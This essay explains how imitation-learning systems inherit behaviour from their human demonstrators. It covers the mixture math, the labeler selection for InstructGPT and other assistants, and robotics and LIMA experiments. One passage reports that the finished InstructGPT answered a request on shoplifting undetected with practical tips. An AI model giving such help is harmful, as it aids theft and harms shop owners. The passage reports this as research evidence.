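# Choosing whose demonstrations an AI imitator learns from

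## What does an imitator take from the people it copies?

Imitation learning methods train an AI system on recordings of people doing a task. Each recording, such as a written answer to a question or the movements of a robot arm while a person steers it, is a demonstration. The person is the demonstrator, and the trained system is the imitator. Developers use imitation when good behaviour is easier to show than to define, as is the case for most of what people want from a chatbot. Someone has to decide whose behaviour to record, and that decision affects everyone who later uses the system.

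The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioural cloning. A training program shows the model a situation from a demonstration, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next action. The program then adjusts the model to make the action the demonstrator took more probable. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of one.

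An assistant such as ChatGPT learns by imitation twice. In pretraining, it learns from an enormous body of internet text, written by people who didn't choose to be demonstrators. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from a far smaller set of example answers to prompts. In the classic method, the developer pays labelers to write these answers. Labelers also compare several of the model's outputs and judge which are better. These comparisons help train a separate reward model to predict labelers' judgements, rather than giving the assistant examples to imitate. Reinforcement learning then shifts the assistant towards outputs that the reward model scores highly.

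*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports how much data went into each stage of training InstructGPT, OpenAI's reworking of GPT-3. About 40 contractors supplied the human data. The fine-tuning set held demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. The comparison set covered 33,000 prompts, with four to nine outputs to rank for each, and the reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025) that all laboratories followed the same order of stages at the start of 2025, and that during the year they added another major stage, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answer to a mathematics or coding problem.

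### The mixture of demonstrators

Behavioural cloning minimises a quantity called the log loss:

L(π) = −E[ log π(a|h) ]

Here h is the history, everything the model has seen so far; a is the action the demonstrator took next; π(a|h) is the probability the imitator gave to that action; and E is the average over all steps of all demonstrations. The loss on each step depends only on this probability, regardless of how good the action was. It is 0.69 if the imitator gave the action a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if it gave it 1%.

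Now suppose that the data are unlimited and the model is flexible enough to fit any pattern. Each history h turns up again and again, and demonstrators follow it with action a in some fraction q(a|h) of cases. The average loss at that history is

−Σ_a q(a|h) log π(a|h) = H(q) + D(q‖π)

H(q) is the entropy of the demonstrators' choices, which measures how varied they are and does not depend on the imitator. D(q‖π) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between q and π. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Training can therefore do no better than π = q, where the imitator takes each action as often as the pool of demonstrators took it after the same history.

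Since the pool consists of individuals, q splits up by person:

π(a|h) = Σ_k p(k|h) π_k(a|h)

The sum Σ_k adds up the contributions of the demonstrators, indexed by k. π_k(a|h) is the probability that demonstrator k would take action a after history h, and p(k|h) is the probability, given h, that k is the one acting. The sum is a mixture of the demonstrators, and its weights p(k|h) follow Bayes' rule. Each weight starts at k's share of the data, rises relative to the others with every action more typical of k than of them, and falls with every action k would seldom take. If different people answer different prompts, the prompt also changes the weights.

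*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) derives a version of this formula for the case where every expert is equally likely to label any input, so the weights are equal and constant. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lets the weights depend on the input, because a lawyer is more likely than most people to comment on a question of law. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) applies the weights to competing models of a single demonstrator, and its imitator acts alone only when it is sure that the demonstrator might act that way.

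The shifting weights make a large difference. Suppose 100 demonstrators contribute equal amounts of data. Ninety-five are careful and err on 1% of steps, five are careless and err on 30%, and each person's errors are independent from step to step. On its first step, the imitator errs with probability 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.0245, or 2.45%, the pool's average. Careless people account for 0.015 of that 0.0245, so if the imitator does err, there is about a 61% chance that it is now continuing a careless person's work. Its chance of erring on the next step is then 0.6122 × 0.30 + 0.3878 × 0.01, or about 18.8%. The same arithmetic gives the other rows of this table.

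| History so far | Chance that the imitator is continuing a careless person | Chance of an error on the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 2.45% |
| One error | 61% | 18.8% |
| Two errors | 98% | 29.4% |
| Ten correct steps | 0.2% | 1.05% |
| One error, then ten correct steps | 4.7% | 2.4% |

Over a long task, then, each run of the imitator resembles one kind of person. If it does a 100-step task many times, about 95 runs in every 100 contain roughly one error each and the other five contain about thirty each. A system that copied only the average would make two or three errors in every run. Whoever picks the demonstrators could therefore see a harmless average and miss that five careless people ruin one run in twenty. Their influence also depends on how much they write. If the careless work twice as fast as the careful, they contribute about 9.5% of the data, and the error rate on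 the first step rises to about 3.8%. An error that everybody makes is a different problem, because nothing earlier in the run can shift the imitator towards someone who gets it right.

### Signs of the mixture in trained models

Chess offers a fairly close test, because players have ratings. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a small language model on 16 million human games to predict the next character of the game record. The model had no access to the ratings, but it formed something like p(k|h) internally. A simple classifier using the model's internal activations could tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% using an untrained network's activations.

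It also seems to have affected play. From the normal starting position, the model won 69.6% of its games against the lowest level of the chess program Stockfish. When Karvonen opened the games with 20 random moves, it won 16.7%. Part of that drop could come from the strangeness of the positions. But when Karvonen added a "high skill" direction to the model's activations, with no further training, the win rate rose to 43.2%. He suggests that the model had been predicting the moves of weak players. The recovery fits that explanation well, but a good part of the drop remains unexplained. A related chess model, Maia-2, takes the player's rating as an input. *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes Maia-2's training target as that player's moves, including mistakes.

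Computer code shows a similar pattern. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a 2021 result on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. Larger versions wrote more correct code overall, but the gap between their performance on clean prompts and on prompts with subtle bugs was wider. Buggy code in the training text probably tends to be followed by more buggy code, so a better imitator would be more likely to add bugs when the prompt already has them. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) found that code models tend to reproduce bugs rather than fixes, even though their training data contain more fixes.

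In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to the careless-worker example. They gave language models a dictionary that paired words with numbers and asked them to keep a running total as they received one word per turn. Then they rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. They scored each update separately, so a wrong total at one turn did not by itself make the next answer wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 still fell as the share of errors rose, even in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect. Sinha and colleagues propose, as one explanation, that reinforcement learning weakens the tendency to continue a text in the most likely way.

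Reasoning does not remove the difficulty everywhere. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models wrong draft solutions and mostly saw accuracy drop by 10–20%, with smaller losses in the strongest models. On hard problems from one mathematics competition, a single wrong draft lowered the accuracy of the open model GPT-OSS-20B from about 52% to 17.5%, but that of GPT-5 only from 88.75% to 88.13%. These results are weaker evidence for the mixture because, on an arithmetic puzzle, the new solutions stayed close in structure to the particular draft, which looks more like reusing its reasoning than inferring a careless author.

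Later training can reduce the effect of errors in the context. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested a group of models that included GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that performance fell by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding when the conversation contained mistakes. When they trained models by reinforcement learning with deliberate errors in the context, results when the context contained mistakes were 43–60% better than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

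None of these experiments followed individual labelers through supervised fine-tuning. The same algebra applies to labelers, but the evidence comes from chess players, internet text and the models' own earlier output.

### Sampling temperature

An imitator assigns a probability to every possible action, and the software that runs it uses a setting called the sampling temperature, τ, to turn those probabilities into one choice. The software raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. At τ = 1, the choices follow the learned mixture. Lowering τ below 1 shifts probability from less likely actions to more likely ones, and as τ approaches zero, the imitator always takes the most likely action.

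Suppose that 60 of 100 equally productive labelers begin their answers on contested subjects by saying that people disagree, and the other 40 go straight to the arguments. At a sampling temperature of τ = 1, the imitator begins 60% of its answers by saying that people disagree. At τ = 0.5, it does so in 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%, of them. As τ approaches zero, the share approaches 100%, and the imitator stops going straight to the arguments as the other 40 labelers did.

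Lowering the temperature reduces scattered errors. Even a careless person in the earlier example acts correctly on 70% of steps, so at temperatures near zero the ideal imitator stops making errors. At τ = 0.5, its chance of a second error in a row falls from 18.8% to about 5%. This is one way an imitator can outperform everyone it learned from. When Abreu and colleagues trained a model on simulated experts, its accuracy at temperature 1 stayed close to that of a single expert, and the gains appeared at low temperature. At higher temperatures, an imitator still occasionally samples an unlikely action. *Model See, Model Do?* reports cases where the model rated the fix more probable than the bug, but sampling produced the bug anyway. Low temperature doesn't help when the most common behaviour is wrong, because the imitator then makes that mistake every time.

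### The average data labeler

In November 2024 Karpathy objected to the mystique around "asking an AI", writing that people are really consulting "some mashup spirit of its average data labeler". The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher explains what "Ask the AI" really means* also reports his follow-up, in which he said that asking an AI how to run a government is like asking Mary from Ohio to answer for $10, with 30 minutes for research and a 100-page company handbook on how to answer. He added that companies hire specialists for specialised topics, so physicians answer the medical questions and top mathematicians help with the mathematics.

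The remark fits the formula reasonably well, except for the word "average". The ideal imitator averages over all labelers only before it has any history, and a user's prompt already counts as history. Suppose physicians wrote 2% of all demonstrations but 80% of the answers to medical prompts. The imitator would then give physicians 80% of the weight on a medical question. Karpathy's caveat therefore follows from the formula, as long as the prompt makes clear which specialists would have answered it.

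Mary's handbook also matters. π_k describes how a person behaves on the job, under the company's instructions, and the imitator copies that behaviour even if the person would act differently at home. Karpathy's example was the stock reply that something is "a debated question", which labelers write because their instructions require neutrality. Whoever writes the handbook may influence this sort of behaviour more than any choice among labelers does.

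Karpathy's remark describes an assistant's tone and format better than its knowledge. Much of what an assistant can say about Amsterdam or medicine comes from pretraining, and according to The Decoder, Karpathy described fine-tuning as a change of style that keeps the base knowledge. Preference comparisons and reinforcement learning then move the model further from anything a labeler wrote. The remark is also dated, because a year later Karpathy (2025) was describing models that develop their own problem-solving strategies when trained with automatically checked rewards.

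### Limits of the ideal case

The derivation assumed that every history recurs without end, but real histories mostly occur once. Zhang and colleagues point out that even a billion recorded chess games cannot cover the possible positions beyond about move 15, and a page of text has many more possible continuations than a chess game. For a new history, the data contain no q(a|h) to match, so the imitator has to extrapolate from similar histories. How close it comes to the mixture is then an empirical question. If InstructGPT's 13,000 fine-tuning prompts were split evenly among 40 people, each person would account for about 325, which is not a lot for learning 40 separate ways of answering.

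Developers also don't always want the model that minimizes the log loss. Ouyang and colleagues ran 16 passes over their demonstrations, although the model's predictions of unseen demonstrations got worse after the first. They kept going because further passes raised both the reward model's scores and people's ratings of the answers. A model trained this way probably gives too much probability to the exact answers in its training set, and the formula is only a rough guide to what it does elsewhere.

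Fine-tuning also starts from a model that already has habits. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) treat a pretrained model as a mixture over the many people who wrote its training text, though they claim this only for an idealised limit of representative data and complete training. They argue that later training moves the model away from that mixture towards a single voice. In their tests on open models, the pretrained versions predicted human conversation about as well as their own output, while the fine-tuned versions predicted their own output very well and human conversation much less well. The comparison covers all training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning, so it cannot show how much of the narrowing is due to demonstrations.

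The labelers' examples therefore adjust a mixture that the model already learned in pretraining. In situations those examples do not cover, the model relies mainly on what it learned from the pretraining text, and the developer chose hardly any of the people who wrote that text.

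## How were the demonstrators of the first AI assistants chosen?

The best-documented demonstrators are those who helped train InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues recruited a team of about 40 through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, which supplies human-labeled data to AI developers. The same team wrote the demonstrations, made the preference comparisons and carried out the main evaluations of the final models. Earlier projects that collected human preferences had mostly dealt with summaries, but InstructGPT had to handle whatever OpenAI's customers sent in, some of it on controversial subjects. The researchers therefore wanted labelers who were good at spotting potential harm and sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups.

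### What the labelers wrote

The labelers wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 prompts in the demonstration training set, or 89%, as well as the answers. Customers wrote the other 1,430 prompts. In the comparison set, about 80% of the prompts came from customers.

OpenAI asked labelers to write some prompts from scratch, varying the tasks, and to base others on uses that customers had described when applying for access to its models. Labelers also wrote instructions with several worked examples, such as a request to classify the sentiment of tweets, followed by tweets and their correct labels. OpenAI turned each set of K worked examples into K training examples. Each training example had the model learn the answer to a different worked example, with the other K − 1 in the prompt. A labeler who classified six tweets could supply six of the 13,000 prompts, so the set contains fewer than 13,000 separate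 pieces of work.

Most of the answers were short. The median demonstration was 18 tokens long, about one sentence, for prompts that labelers had written, and 39 tokens for customers' prompts. So in supervised fine-tuning, the model mostly learned to imitate about 40 people answering their own questions, often in a line or two.

### The screening test

OpenAI judged applicants on four criteria. One was how often they agreed with the researchers about which text was sensitive. To test this, the researchers collected and labelled prompts and model outputs, some of which could provoke strong negative feelings because they were, for instance, toxic, sexual, violent or political. Another criterion was how closely applicants' rankings matched the researchers' when they ranked several model outputs for the same customer prompt by overall quality.

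Applicants also wrote demonstrations for a few sensitive prompts that needed nuanced answers. The researchers rated each demonstration from 1 to 7 and averaged each applicant's ratings. For the last criterion, applicants named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire contractors by demographic criteria, and it used this question to help assemble a team that could together recognise sensitive content about many groups.

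The researchers used soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on flagging and on ranking, and 6 out of 7 for the demonstrations. They made the final selection by their own judgement, using anonymised results. They did not publish the number of applicants, so outsiders cannot tell how selective the process was.

On three of the four criteria, a good applicant was someone whose work OpenAI's researchers agreed with or liked. Someone with a defensible but different idea of which political remarks are offensive would have lost marks for it. Screening this way is reasonable if the aim is to get many hours of work done to the researchers' standard, but it probably made the labelers' judgements more alike than their backgrounds were. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model follows the preferences of its researchers as well as its labelers, which is relevant to whether they have the right to decide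 how it behaves.

The writing test used delicate questions, which were only a small part of the writing job. According to OpenAI's annotations, which do not cover every prompt, 0.9% of the demonstration prompts had sensitive content, compared with 6.9% of the comparison prompts. A high score on a delicate question gives little information about how well someone would rewrite a paragraph or extract names from an article, so the test was better suited to choosing people who would notice harm than to choosing good all-round writers. Testing delicate questions could still be justified, because a bad answer to one could do more damage than a clumsy summary.

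OpenAI picked its labelers partly for their ability to recognize harmful content, but its instructions partly worked against that choice. While labelers were producing the training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. It reversed the order for the final evaluations. When someone asked the finished model how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it replied with a paragraph of practical tips. The researchers attributed this to the priority on helpfulness in the training data. This is fairly good evidence that the instructions can matter more than the choice of labelers, although the data behind the behaviour included comparisons as well as demonstrations.

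### Who the labelers were

Nineteen labelers answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. About 74% of them were under 35, and none was 65 or older. Filipinos and Bangladeshis made up 22% each and Americans 17%, while seven other nationalities had one person each. The highest qualification was an undergraduate degree for 53% and a master's degree for 37%, and nobody had a doctorate. The numbers of men and women were nearly equal. Judging by these answers, a young graduate from the Philippines or Bangladesh was more typical of this team than Karpathy's Mary from Ohio.

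These numbers are very small. The 22% who were Filipino were four people, and about half the team did not reply. The survey also counts each person equally, whereas an imitator gives more weight to people who write more. If the three Americans had each written four times as many demonstrations as each of the others, they would have written 44% of the demonstrations by the 18 people who gave a nationality (12 of every 27), instead of 17%. OpenAI's tables give the average number of prompts per customer, but not the average number of demonstrations per labeler.

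### The labelers who skipped the test

Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group from the same vendors, without a screening test, and used none of its work for training. These held-out labelers agreed with one another 77.3% of the time (±1.3 percentage points), compared with 72.6% (±1.5) for the screened labelers. Both groups preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's at about the same rate.

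Agreement is a poor measure of quality, so the held-out result does not show that the screening achieved nothing. People can agree because they all reward the same superficial feature, such as length. People who are better at spotting harm might disagree more, because they have to weigh problems that others miss. The result does count against the idea that the screening produced an unusually like-minded team.

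The similar preferences between models are weaker evidence than they look, because the choice was often easy. GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions. In one example OpenAI chose as an illustration, a user asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with more ideas for writing exercises, while InstructGPT wrote the story. The screened labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time. A group would need quite unusual tastes to reverse a result like that, so agreement on it is little evidence that groups would agree on finer distinctions.

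In a harder test of the reward model, OpenAI divided the labelers who had supplied comparisons into five groups, trained on four and tried to predict the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was about 70% both for the labelers whose data was used in training and for the group left out, with a gap of no more than three points. The reward model had therefore learned something that carried over from one labeler to another. But the labelers in all five groups had passed the screening test, so the experiment does not show whether screening was useful.

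Neither check measured anyone's ability to write. Many people can recognise a good answer that they could not have written, so unscreened labelers might judge answers as well as the screened ones and still write worse demonstrations. OpenAI could have tested this by asking both groups to answer the same prompts and fine-tuning a separate copy of GPT-3 on each set of answers. The main cost would have been paying a second group to write, since fine-tuning the largest model on demonstrations took only about 0.13% of the computation used for GPT-3's original training.

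The held-out labelers also came from the same two vendors as the team whose preferences they confirmed, so the two groups had a lot in common. Ouyang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. They say the field still needs to study broader groups of users, and prompts on which people disagree about what the model should do.

### Anthropic's crowd workers

Anthropic vetted its labelers much more lightly. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, began with US workers on Amazon's marketplace MTurk who held its "master" qualification. They assessed only the roughly 20 most prolific workers, who produced about 80% of the data, and kept those whose conversations with the model were sophisticated and varied. They later added freelancers from Upwork after similar spot-checks. They had also tried MTurk's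 general and international workforce, whose data seemed considerably worse, though they did not study this systematically.

Anthropic's researchers guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also be better judges of the model's replies. They did not filter workers by how often they agreed with the researchers. When the researchers later checked about 320 two-option comparisons, the workers agreed with them only about 63% of the time. Random choices would have agreed 50% of the time.

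The low figure did less harm than one might expect. Anthropic's largest preference model, which learned from these workers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. This is probably because the model learned which reply most workers would choose, which removed some of each person's random error. As with a low sampling temperature, this does not help when most people make the same mistake. For example, Anthropic's workers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. A demonstrator who was equally careless about links would put broken ones into the answers that the imitator copies.

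These workers gave preference comparisons, not demonstrations. They wrote the user's side of each conversation and chose between two replies from the model, and Anthropic had no stage of supervised fine-tuning on answers written by labelers. Anthropic tested their writing even though their contribution was their judgement, whereas OpenAI mainly tested the judgement of people who would also write answers for the model to copy. Bai and colleagues conjectured that the two skills go together, in which case it would hardly matter which one a developer tests, but the 63% figure gives this little support.

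### Volunteers

In 2023 an open-source project called OpenAssistant tried to build a public alternative to the laboratories' private data. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a website where more than 13,500 volunteers wrote prompts, replied as the assistant and rated one another's messages. The assistant messages are demonstrations, and the dataset has 69,614 of them, in conversations across 35 languages. A small part of the dataset is machine-written.

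OpenAssistant relied on checking people's work after they had written it. Volunteers earned points for each task, with more for replying as the assistant because it took more effort. They gained further points if others ranked the reply highly and could lose points if others marked it as spam or voted it down. The site automatically removed messages that several people had flagged as spam. Moderators also had a "Trollboard", a ranking of the users with the most negative labels, reports and down-votes, so they could see whose work to inspect first.

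This system can remove nonsense easily. It is less suited to catching a bias that most volunteers share, because the people who write the answers also decide which answers are good. Most of the 270 volunteers who answered a survey on the project's chat server identified as male, but they made up only about 2% of the contributors and were interested enough to follow the project there.

Open recruitment also left the make-up of the group partly to chance. Kilcher and colleagues attribute the large amount of Spanish in the data to publicity from well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning. A small number of very active users wrote a significant share of the messages, so data from a pool of 13,500 people can resemble data from a much smaller group.

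### Employees

The software company Databricks had a commercial reason to find its own demonstrators, because OpenAI's terms forbade using ChatGPT's output to train a competitor. Many earlier open models, including Databricks's first version of Dolly, had learned from that output. According to Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), the company asked its 5,000 employees to write examples and made a game of it. They produced about 15,000 pairs of prompts and responses for Dolly 2.0. ThePrint reported that Databricks then vetted the data for quality, and that its chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, estimated the cost at millions of dollars, which would be over $130 per pair even if the total were only two million.

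Databricks kept its guidelines short so that more employees would finish the task, and warned users of the data that this might have made the answers less consistent. It told employees not to use generative AI, and to take nothing from the web except Wikipedia. Halfway through, it let them answer questions that colleagues had written, but asked them to choose only those they could reasonably expect to get right. This is an easy way to match questions to people who know the answers, provided that they judge their own knowledge accurately.

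If every employee had taken part, each would have written about three examples, compared with more than 300 for each InstructGPT labeler. When each person writes so few, habits shared across the workforce can influence the model far more than any one person's habits. Ghodsi told Tech Brew that the sample covered 40 countries and many different jobs, but that it was "a tech company and mostly male employees", with very few doctors or musicians. He thought this was acceptable for a model that businesses would use for specific tasks.

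### What the developers disclosed

Some developers in this period published more information about their labelers than others. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) compares demographic figures from several early projects but gives no total number of participants for two of them, one of which is DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow. The Sparrow paper, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), reports that all the participants lived in the United Kingdom and spoke English as their first language, and that 81% were white.

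| Project | What people supplied | People with demographic data | Under 35 | Location or nationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Demonstrations and comparisons | 19 of about 40 | 74% | Mostly Filipino, Bangladeshi and American |
| Anthropic's 2022 assistant | Comparisons | 28 | 46% | MTurk workers lived in the United States |
| Sparrow | Judgements of outputs | 533 | 48% | All lived in the United Kingdom |

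An outsider would need to know more than the labelers' age and nationality. Pay affects who takes the job and how long they spend on each answer. OpenAI reported that 17 of the 19 survey respondents felt fairly paid, but not what it paid them. It did publish the labelers' instructions for the final evaluations, with an excerpt in the paper and a link to the full text. OpenAssistant was more open about the work. Kilcher and colleagues published their guidelines, a chart of how unevenly the volunteers contributed, and the messages, including a separate file of those the site had filtered out as spam.

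## When do experts make better demonstrators than crowd workers?

A developer that asks for expert demonstrators may want people who are skilled at the task, such as surgeons who can close a wound well. It may want people who can write a clear example, which is a different skill, because a good surgeon can leave out many steps when describing the job. Or it may want people with good judgement on contested matters, such as how much to tell a frightened patient. In its screening test for InstructGPT, OpenAI looked mainly for good judgement.

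Most of the controlled evidence concerns skill at the task. It is clearest in robotics, where researchers can count how often the robot succeeds.

### Skilled and unskilled robot operators

In the robomimic study, *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) recorded people steering robot arms remotely. For each of several tasks, one experienced operator gave 200 demonstrations, and a group of six operators (two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced) gave 50 each, for a total of 300. They trained imitators on different parts of this data, some with plain behavioural cloning, which used only the current situation, and others with a version that had a memory of recent steps.

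The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded on two simulated tasks: fitting a square nut onto a rod, and moving a drink can from one bin to another.

| Demonstrators | Demonstrations | Nut, plain | Nut, with memory | Can, plain | Can, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two experienced | 100 | 58.7 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 99.3 |
| Two adequate | 100 | 27.3 | 45.3 | 72.0 | 95.3 |
| Two inexperienced | 100 | 22.0 | 39.3 | 56.7 | 92.0 |
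| Two experienced, two inexperienced | 200 | 46.7 | 73.3 | 76.0 | 100 |
| All six | 300 | 52.7 | 78.0 | 86.0 | 100 |
| One experienced | 200 | 78.7 | 84.0 | 95.3 | 100 |

With equal amounts of data, the demonstrators' skill made a large difference on the harder task but little on the easier one once the imitator had a memory. Whether adding unskilled people's demonstrations helps depends on the imitator. On the nut task, adding 100 demonstrations from the inexperienced pair lowered the plain imitator's success rate from 58.7% to 46.7%, but raised that of the imitator with memory from 66.0% to 73.3%. One possible reason is that an imitator that remembers the last few movements has some evidence of whether it is continuing a skilled or a clumsy person's work, while one that sees only the present has to blend the two. Memory also helps with data from a single operator, though, because people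 act on more than what is in front of them at that moment. Other methods estimate each contributor's skill from the data.

The single operator's 200 demonstrations also beat 200 from the experienced and adequate pairs combined, by 84% to 74% on the nut task with memory. One person's demonstrations may be easier to imitate because they are more consistent, or this operator may have been better than the others. With only two people in each group, it is hard to tell which.

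Later work gives some support to the idea that consistency matters. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways competent operators differ. They may take different routes to the same goal, which gives the imitator useful alternatives, or follow the same route at different speeds, which mostly adds noise. When the researchers evened out the speeds but kept the different routes, performance rose by 15%, about as much as they would have gained from 2.5 times the pretraining data. Some of the researchers work for AgiBot, which makes the robots they used.

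A better interface can also make up for part of a novice's lack of skill. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues, 2026), 18 novices and four experts steered a simulated robot hand to put a mug in a box. The experts succeeded in 90% of their trials. Six novices saw the hand's real shape and succeeded in 53%. Another six saw only markers at its joints and fingertips, with the thumb and index finger emphasised, and succeeded in 73.5%. The marker display closed more than half of the gap with the experts, but with six people per group the size of the effect is very uncertain.

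The novices' successful demonstrations were not always good training data. Demonstrations from the group with the emphasised thumb and finger gave the worst results of the three novice groups (46.3%) when the imitator observed the scene through a depth camera, but the best (57.3%) when it received the positions of the markers instead. People's movements depend on what they can see, so those movements may appear inconsistent in training data that lacks the same information. The recording method also matters. *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025) found that guiding the arm by hand produced better training data than the other methods it compared.

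Even a very good demonstrator may pass on only part of a skill. In *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* (2026), one imitator and its expert both completed 100 out of 100 attempts at normal speed. At double speed, which was still within the range of the demonstrations, the expert completed 84 and the imitator 53. Testing only at normal speed would have missed this gap.

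### A thousand good examples

The best-known case for a small set of careful demonstrations in language is LIMA, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made by fine-tuning Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMa on 1,000 examples. They wrote 200 of the answers themselves and took 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a creative writing forum on Reddit and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks.

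The researchers mostly selected demonstrations rather than demonstrators. Nobody checked the qualifications of the people who answered on Stack Exchange. The researchers took the top answer to a popular question if readers had given it a score of at least 10, then removed answers that were too short, too long or written in the first person. The answers the researchers wrote themselves averaged 334 tokens, far longer than most InstructGPT demonstrations.

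Crowd workers compared LIMA's responses to 300 prompts with those of other models. They judged LIMA's responses at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as those of an OpenAI model trained with human feedback 65% of the time. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples written by another model. In a more controlled test, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers, with and without their filters. ChatGPT graded the results and scored the filtered version half a point higher on a six-point scale. The filters selected for both style and quality, so either or both could explain the higher score. The test also doesn't show whether a professor would have written better answers than a crowd worker, because it didn't have professors and crowd workers answer the same prompts.

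Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it which format to use with users. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. If they are right, a developer should look for people who write clear, consistent answers, and should not pay much extra for knowledge that the model already has.

Some later results fit this. Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested the very crude rule of keeping only the longest answers. On the 15,000 examples written by Databricks employees, fine-tuning on the 1,000 longest answers gave a better model than fine-tuning on all of them, while fine-tuning on the 1,000 that ChatGPT had rated highest gave a worse one. GPT-4 judged the models' answers, and language models used as judges tend to favour long answers. Shen checked 50 of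 GPT-4's verdicts by hand and found four in which it had preferred a worse answer for its detail, so the bias probably explains only part of the result.

A pleasant format can hide poor work. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of new problems and the mathematics copy 46.5%, yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA copy's answers to the same problems 84.4% of the time. A developer relying on general impressions would have chosen the demonstrations that produced the model worse at mathematics.

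They also found that style stopped improving much after about 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving as they added more. Accuracy grew roughly as D^(1/b), where D is the number of examples and b is a constant for a given model and task. Each doubling of the data therefore multiplies accuracy by about 2^(1/b), though this can't continue once accuracy approaches 100%. All three did the work at Scale AI, which sells training data and so benefits if more of it is useful, but the gap on mathematics is too large to dismiss for that reason.

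The disagreement is partly about what "learned in pretraining" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, make it measurable with the quantity

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

T is a task, δ is the required score, θ is the model's weights, and P_θ is a program that can use those weights. C is the length of the shortest such program that reaches the score, including any examples or weight changes it has to carry. If C is small, the model already contains most of what the task needs.

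The shortest program that works is impossible to compute, so the researchers looked for short ones. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. But they found that a model fresh from pretraining could need megabytes or gigabytes of further information to reach its best scores, and that later training cut this by several orders of magnitude. An ability may therefore be present after pretraining but still take a lot of teaching to bring out. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that post-training altered early layers of the models it studied and changed their judgements as well as their output format. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that good enough demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would not have produced by itself.

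I think LIMA's claim holds up well for tone and layout but rather badly for reasoning, where what the examples demonstrate matters a lot.

### Copying an answer without the knowledge behind it

Behavioural cloning trains a model to produce the expert's words even if it lacks the knowledge behind them. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) studied a case where the demonstrator was ChatGPT rather than a person. They fine-tuned weaker models on up to 150 million tokens of mostly ChatGPT conversations and asked about 70 crowd workers to compare the models' outputs with ChatGPT's. The workers rated about 70% of the best imitator's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

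Fine-tuning did not improve the models' results on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, and sometimes made them worse. When asked how one machine learning method improves on another, an imitator gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was completely wrong. The crowd workers had neither the expertise nor the time to notice such errors. This is a reason to have experts check answers, even when crowd workers write them.

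Imitation worked much better when Gudibande and colleagues trained on a narrow set of examples. With about 6,000 examples resembling one test of factual questions, the imitator improved a lot on that test. Their negative result is therefore mainly evidence that training on a broad sample of a strong demonstrator's answers does not transfer the demonstrator's general ability.

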